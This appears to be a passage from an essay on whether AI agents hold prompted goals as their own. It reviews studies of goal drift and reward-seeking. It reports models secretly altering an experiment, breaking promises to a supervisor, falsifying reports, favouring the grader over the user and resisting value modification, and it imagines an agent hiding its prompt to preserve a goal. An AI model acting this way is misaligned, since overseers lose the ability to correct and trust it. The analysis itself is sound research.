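Reasoning training does not stop small models from relying on familiar rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent when the problems stated rules contrary to fact. The model's chains of thought showed it falling back on what it had memorized.

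Larger models have similar trouble with the rules of chess, which are the same in every position. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on well-known openings and on boards with randomly placed pieces. All the models proposed illegal moves much more often on the random boards. GPT-5 played better when it reasoned more, but the relative gain from each token of reasoning was smaller on unfamiliar boards. The models had no tools, though a short program could have checked whether each move was legal.

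Tools make a very large difference, as two studies of obscure programming languages show. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) set 80 short problems, such as adding numbers or checking brackets, in languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and programs in Shakespeare take the form of a play. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but very few in these languages, even with full documentation in their prompts. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave the same problems to coding agents that could keep files, run programs without limit and submit up to three answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the two models tested in both studies. The prompted figures are the best from five prompting methods, some of which allowed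 a few rounds of feedback.

| Language | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompted | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The strongest agents often avoided writing the awkward languages directly. They wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, then tested and corrected those programs. When the researchers prohibited this, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79. The agents had in effect built something unfamiliar from familiar parts, which is what the reply to the objector requires. But weaker agents could not do this from a description alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to use the same strategy, but it solved 64 when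 given a small library of working Python code.

*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two invented worlds that contradict what a model has already learned, whereas Brainfuck is strange but does not contradict it. In one world, a programming language silently changes every number, so that a command to print 100 prints 127, and some commands count positions differently from the manual. In the other, the rules of logical inference are altered. The researchers gave ten recent systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the complete true rules and tested them without tools. The systems scored 96 to 100 per cent in the logic world but only 29 to 85 per cent in the programming world.

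In the programming world, systems that experimented with the language before reading its rules usually did better than systems that only read the rules, by a median of 14.5 percentage points. They therefore learned something from practice that they did not get from the full text. After experimenting without the rules, systems wrote down what they believed the rules were. When they correctly stated every rule that a task needed, they solved it only 73.4 per cent of the time.

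Two of the altered rules shifted positions in a list, and 51 of the 70 tasks depended on at least one of them. A similar error would ruin the lights goal. If the user numbers the lights from zero and the agent numbers them from one, the agent reads the list as a different set of lights. It then perfectly pursues a different parity goal, and is right on only half of all panels. A user can catch this by checking a few verdicts, since the chance of ten correct verdicts from the wrong list is about one in a thousand.

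The newest models still fail at hard problems that require unfamiliar reasoning. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on working out how chess positions must have arisen. The model has contributed new results on gaps between prime numbers, but it failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 with code. In one failed attempt, it produced a legal game of 47 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and gave an incorrect argument that no 45-move game could reach the position because a pawn blocked a bishop. In the 45-move solution, the bishop passes before the pawn gets there. Pricope chose most of the 12 puzzles partly because models had failed on them, and such puzzles are also hard for people, so these results are weak evidence of how often unfamiliarity alone causes failure.

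Models also still do worse with open-ended premises than with ones that have definite consequences. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on the long-term effects of imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but no model came close to a perfect score, and all did better where scientific or technical laws determine what follows. Models would probably also handle the lights goal better than flourishing.

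### Goals that a human might plausibly have

One reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that models trained on human text can pursue any goal that is plausible given that text, which would mean roughly any goal a human might have. How many goals this rules out depends on what counts as having a goal.

Models can competently pursue goals that hardly anyone has wanted for their own sake, such as having an odd number of 50 arbitrary lights on or writing a sorting program in Brainfuck. A model can have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible lists of lights in training. Even a hundred trillion lists would cover only about one in 10¹⁵ of the ways to choose 50 lights from 100. But the training text is full of people carrying out arbitrary instructions in exercises, games, recipes and programs, which makes it plausible that someone given a list will use that list, whatever is on it.

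If pursuing a goal for a reward counts as having it, the suggestion excludes very little. The people in Yudkowsky's thought experiment make paperclips for pay, and they could also be paid to work on lights or almost anything else an employer could describe.

The evidence supports a weaker version, in which familiarity affects how much effort a goal takes and how reliably an agent pursues it. o1 used more reasoning on rare tasks, models made errors under altered rules that they could recite, and programming in Brainfuck required tools and a strategy that only the stronger agents found. That fits Millidge's view that flexibility takes a lot of effort. The effort has fallen quickly for goals with exact descriptions, because an agent can translate them into a language it knows well and check the result. For goals like flourishing, it has no such language, and the only check is people's judgment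 of the cases.

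## Whether an agent that pursues a described goal holds it as its own

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, but an agent that keeps an odd number of the chosen lights on because a user asked may want this only as a means to something else, like the attendant paid by the hour. Whether it does depends on what counts as the agent and on how that agent would react if someone changed its instructions.

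### Three readings of the same behaviour

On the instruction-following reading, the agent's final goal is to carry out its user's instructions, and the odd number is a means to that. On the working-goal reading, the odd number is itself a final goal while the description governs the agent's planning. On the whole-system reading, the goal belongs to a larger system made up of the language model, the prompt that the software supplies at every step, and the notes that serve as memory, and the model has no final goal of its own.

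Bostrom's condition for having a goal was that the goal play a part in the agent's decisions. In the lights example, one can test this by changing the list. If replacing light 7 with light 8 changes the agent's decisions on about half of all panels, the list plays a part in those decisions. An agent that recites the list but flips switches at random fails the test.

An agent that works competently from its prompt has integrated the described goal with its decisions, but this doesn't indicate whether it holds the goal as its own or pursues it as a means to something else. A means can be as well integrated with decisions as an end. For example, an attendant who works only for wages still consults the list of instructions before touching a switch.

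The test does show that the goal belongs to the model together with its prompt. The model fails without the prompt because nothing in its weights singles out these 50 lights. The same weights may be serving thousands of other users with other prompts, and it would be odd to say the model has all their goals at once. Bostrom noted that software agents can copy themselves, swap memories and rebuild their own architecture, and that it may be better to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies. If the goal belongs to the whole system, an engineer could replace the model with another company's and the system would keep the goal, provided the new model acted on the same prompt.

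The difficulty for this reading is that the model's own dispositions affect its planning. A model trained to refuse certain requests will not plan towards them, whatever the prompt contains, and in some simulated runs Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to. The system's goal is then a compromise between the text and the model's dispositions, though the two conflict little when the goal is harmless, like the lights.

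### Replacing the prompt midway

Suppose an engineer with the proper authority plans to change "odd" to "even" in the prompt at noon. All three readings predict that the agent will keep an even number of the chosen lights on in the afternoon. If the agent knows about the change in advance, the readings predict different behavior in the morning.

Bostrom's argument that agents have a reason to preserve their goals applies only to final goals, because any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns more. An agent whose final goal is to follow instructions therefore has no reason to stop the engineer from changing the prompt. If producing an odd number is a final goal, and that goal extends past noon, the agent has a reason to hide the prompt or save a copy of it for itself. The same holds for the whole system, whose plans would aim at an odd number until the text changed.

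An agent that knows about a change to its goal, does not resist it, and carries on with the new goal is easiest to explain as a follower of instructions. It could also be an agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead to see a reason to resist.

### Wanting to follow an instruction and wanting what it asks for

Let s₀ be the list in the prompt when the agent starts and sₜ the list there on day t, when the panel ends up in state xₜ. An agent that wants the thing it was asked for tries to maximise

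Σ U(s₀, xₜ),

while an agent that wants to satisfy whatever its prompt contains tries to maximise

Σ U(sₜ, xₜ).

Philosophers call the first kind of desire *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what someone said). The two sums are equal until the list changes, so the agent's behaviour before then cannot show which desire it has.

Suppose the agent can change its own prompt by replacing light 7 with light 8. The panel starts each of the next 1,000 days in a random state, and the agent may flip one switch a day. If the agent leaves the list alone, it expects 1,000 successes, whether success means satisfying the old list or satisfying whatever list is in the prompt. If it makes the change, it expects 1,000 successes by the new list but only about 500 by the old one. An agent that wants the panel to satisfy the old list will decline. An agent that wants to satisfy whatever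 its prompt contains is indifferent, so a small incentive would be enough to make it accept. It might even replace the list with an instruction that every panel meets, so that it no longer needs to flip switches.

That agent hardly seems to be following instructions. A more natural instruction-follower wants to do what its user asks, so it also declines the change because the user didn't ask for it, but it would accept the same change from the user. We therefore need both cases, the replaced prompt and the offer to edit, to distinguish the agents.

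Even then, the results need careful interpretation because, as Bostrom pointed out, an agent can have reasons to change a final goal on purpose. It might do so to make a promise credible, to satisfy others who care what its goals are, to save storage space by dropping a part of its goals that will rarely matter, or because it has a final goal about what kind of agent to be. For example, an agent whose final goal concerns the lights could reasonably add the goal of saving electricity to its prompt if the building's owner would otherwise cut the power.

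A researcher could run the test by keeping the agent's instructions in a file the agent can edit. The goal should be laborious, such as finding a pattern whose SHA-512 hash begins with 40 zeros, so that the agent has a reason to switch to an easier one. The two main studies of how well agents keep to a prompted goal did not give agents this option, though the later one did replace the prompt.

### Goal drift

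Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Their agents managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, which is text a developer places before the conversation, set the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails that pressured them to pursue the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

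When the prompt stated the profit goal plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and explicitly instructing it to ignore emissions greatly reduced drift in every model. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

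This fits an agent that is following instructions, or one with a broader motive, such as wanting to be helpful. An agent that wanted profits for their own sake would have little reason to care that stakeholders were worried about groundwater. But if it were trying to do what its employers want, it could take their emails as evidence of what they want, and the stronger wording would remove the doubt.

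In another test, Arike and colleagues prompted the agent to pursue profits temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to switch back. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a means turns into a permanent goal. Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with temporary phases of over 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

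To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more random strings they included, the worse the agents did afterwards. The likely explanation is that the agents were continuing a pattern in their own transcripts, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If this is right, the profit-seeking that carried over was a habit rather than a new final goal, since random strings had a similar effect. By Bostrom's condition, the original goal was still in the prompt but had partly stopped governing decisions.

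In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a more explicit prompt, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Some recognised the correct goal but still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in every version of this test. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where the goal was to put insured patients first.

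Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from maximising profits to minimising emissions and leaving the rest of the transcript as it was. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched.

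The experiment can't show that the models that kept pursuing profits had made profits their own goal, because the transcript still contained 15 steps of profit-seeking, and the researchers could not tell whether the models had ignored the new prompt or failed to notice it. Switching to the new goal doesn't show much either, since all three readings predict it. The readings differ on what an agent would do if it had warning of the change and could prevent it, and the experiment didn't test this.

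Another test put the two goals in conflict, with profits in the system prompt and emissions in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally followed the user. Models differ in whose instructions they put first, so "following instructions" is not a single final goal. These models are a year or more old, and newer versions may rank the system prompt and the user differently.

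In both studies, the goals came from a prompt. Arike and colleagues note that they did not investigate goals acquired in training, and they mention earlier work in which a model tried to protect its values from modification although no prompt asked it to. Bostrom expected agents to protect their final goals in this way, so the behaviour suggests looking for an agent's final goals among those it acquired in training.

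### Following the user or pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program or model called the grader scores a model's attempts. A model that follows instructions and a model that tries to get a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the instructions ask for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

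One of their transcripts resembles the panel of lights case. The user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user's request. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such behaviour is.

For the measurement, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used training rather than writing the grader's preferences into the prompt because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

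The documents had to set two parties against each other, because a model trained to satisfy someone else's preferences can treat almost anything as evidence of those preferences. In early trials, the documents described one party at a time, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style favoured by fictional EU law, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

The researchers applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then cannot finish its coding task without the tool. The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the agent broke its promise.

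| Stage of training | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them nearly seventyfold at the late one. A test that involved falsifying reports gave a similar result. The researchers also used harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models on average sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

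These results complicate the instruction-following reading. If a late-stage model of this kind were running the panel, the odd number could be a means to following the user's instruction, which could itself be a means to getting the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might value approval for itself or seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification, but their method cannot distinguish between the two. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

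It is not yet clear how general the effect is. In December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji reported failing to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This was a course project on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

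Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis about what training produces, because reward is a simple goal that a model can pursue without unnecessary reasoning about means. A model with an unrelated final goal would first have to work out that high scores served that goal. The same argument also supports several goals related to reward.

A trait can spread in training even if nobody rewards it. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts, and that these attempts earn a reward 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the others. If training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its rewards, the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader rises to about 13 per cent after one round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such changes with the Price equation, a formula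 from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. In its simulations, the reward function stays fixed and ignores the trait, but the trait still becomes more common or rarer depending on whether it happens to occur with high or low reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a million training attempts are divided equally among a set of tasks. A trick that works on only one task can be practised in 100,000 attempts if there are 10 tasks, but in only 100 if there are 10,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful on every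 task, so it can be practised in all million attempts either way.

In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes.

But following instructions also works across many environments. Training on varied environments therefore favours both a model that does what the user asks and a model that does what the grader rewards over one that learns a separate trick for each task. Which of the first two it favours depends on the quality of the grading. Where a grader rewards something other than what the user wanted, training pushes the model towards what the grader rewards.

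### Choosing a goal from what a model already knows

In 2024 the alignment researcher Seth Herd proposed that developers let an AI system learn about the world by any method that works, then select some of the concepts it has learned to serve as its goals. Herd compared the problem to teaching an alien what kindness is. A teacher could show the alien many examples of people helping each other and hope it drew the right conclusion. If the teacher could read its mind, they could wait until it thought of something like kindness and say "that!". If the alien knew some of the teacher's language, the teacher could also use the word "kindness".

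Herd gave three examples of such selection. In Steve Byrnes's plan for reinforcement learning agents, developers find the agent's internal representation of a concept and set the weights of the critic, which evaluates the agent's prospects, to favour that concept. In John Wentworth's plan, they find a search process inside a network and redirect it to a different target. In the third, they tell a language-model agent its goal in words.

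Herd's main argument was that prediction teaches richer concepts than reward. When a model predicts what comes next, each error carries detailed information about what happened, whereas a reward is a single number for how good the outcome was. Verdicts on random panels and documents that state the list of lights are an extreme example of this difference.

Herd's examples also differ in whether they can specify the 50 lights as a goal right away. No network already has a concept of these 50 lights, so Byrnes's and Wentworth's methods can't find one until someone teaches the model the list. A sentence can specify the new goal immediately by combining familiar concepts. But a goal written into the critic directly affects the agent's choices, while a goal in a prompt affects them only as much as the model's trained dispositions allow. The goal in the critic is therefore more plausibly the agent's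 own.

One commenter objected that reinforcement learning may already do what Herd proposed. If training a model on human feedback mainly brings out one of the characters it learned to imitate from text, that training also selects from learned knowledge. Even if reinforcement learning instills habits instead, those habits depend on what the system naturally learns first. The commenter added that both accounts probably need qualifying. Herd largely agreed, and suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name for the proposal. Herd thinks feedback also selects a goal, but a poorly specified and possibly dangerous one, which is roughly to do what people like in these contexts.

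Herd also accepted that developers could choose badly, that a concept that fits familiar situations might not fit new ones, and that the concept's meaning could shift if the network kept learning. Partly for these reasons, Herd favoured the modest goal of doing what people mean and checking with them, which would make the agent an instruction-follower by design.

### What training has to supply

On any of the three readings, the model needs some disposition to act on descriptions. A description alone can't give it that disposition, because a model that doesn't act on what it reads won't act on an instruction to do so. Similarly, Cook and colleagues' model needed practice on some functions before it could make much use of the code for other functions. The initial disposition has to come from training or from a programmer who builds it into the surrounding software.

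Limits on what training can teach therefore apply to that disposition, not separately to each of the 10²⁹ lists an agent with it can take up. A general habit of following instructions does not look hard to learn. In the training data, an instruction's words predict the response well, so each example gives gradient descent a clear signal, unlike a verdict on the parity of hidden lights.

The learnability objection holds for some dispositions, which a model can't acquire from examples. Suppose a developer wants a model to follow instructions except when an odd number of the 50 lights on a secret list are on. The developer trains it on examples of compliance and refusal, each showing a random panel of lights. An ordinary network trained in large batches would learn only that assistants refuse about half the time. Yet the developer could describe the exception, including the list of lights, to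 a model that already followed instructions.

On the instruction-following reading, though, all of these lists are subgoals of one final goal, which is to follow instructions. The agent can be told to keep any of 10²⁹ parities, but so far its final goal doesn't change. To make the odd number a final goal, a developer would have to change the agent's disposition to follow instructions, perhaps by training it on text that states the goal, and then check that the agent still pursued the goal when a user asked it to stop.

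Training may also instil a disposition that only resembles the intended one. When the grader rewards what the user asked for, following the user and pleasing the grader lead to the same behaviour, so no learner, however powerful, can tell from any number of these examples which one the developer intended. Examples where the two differ make the problem worse, because training reinforces what the grader rewards and therefore favours pleasing the grader over following the user.
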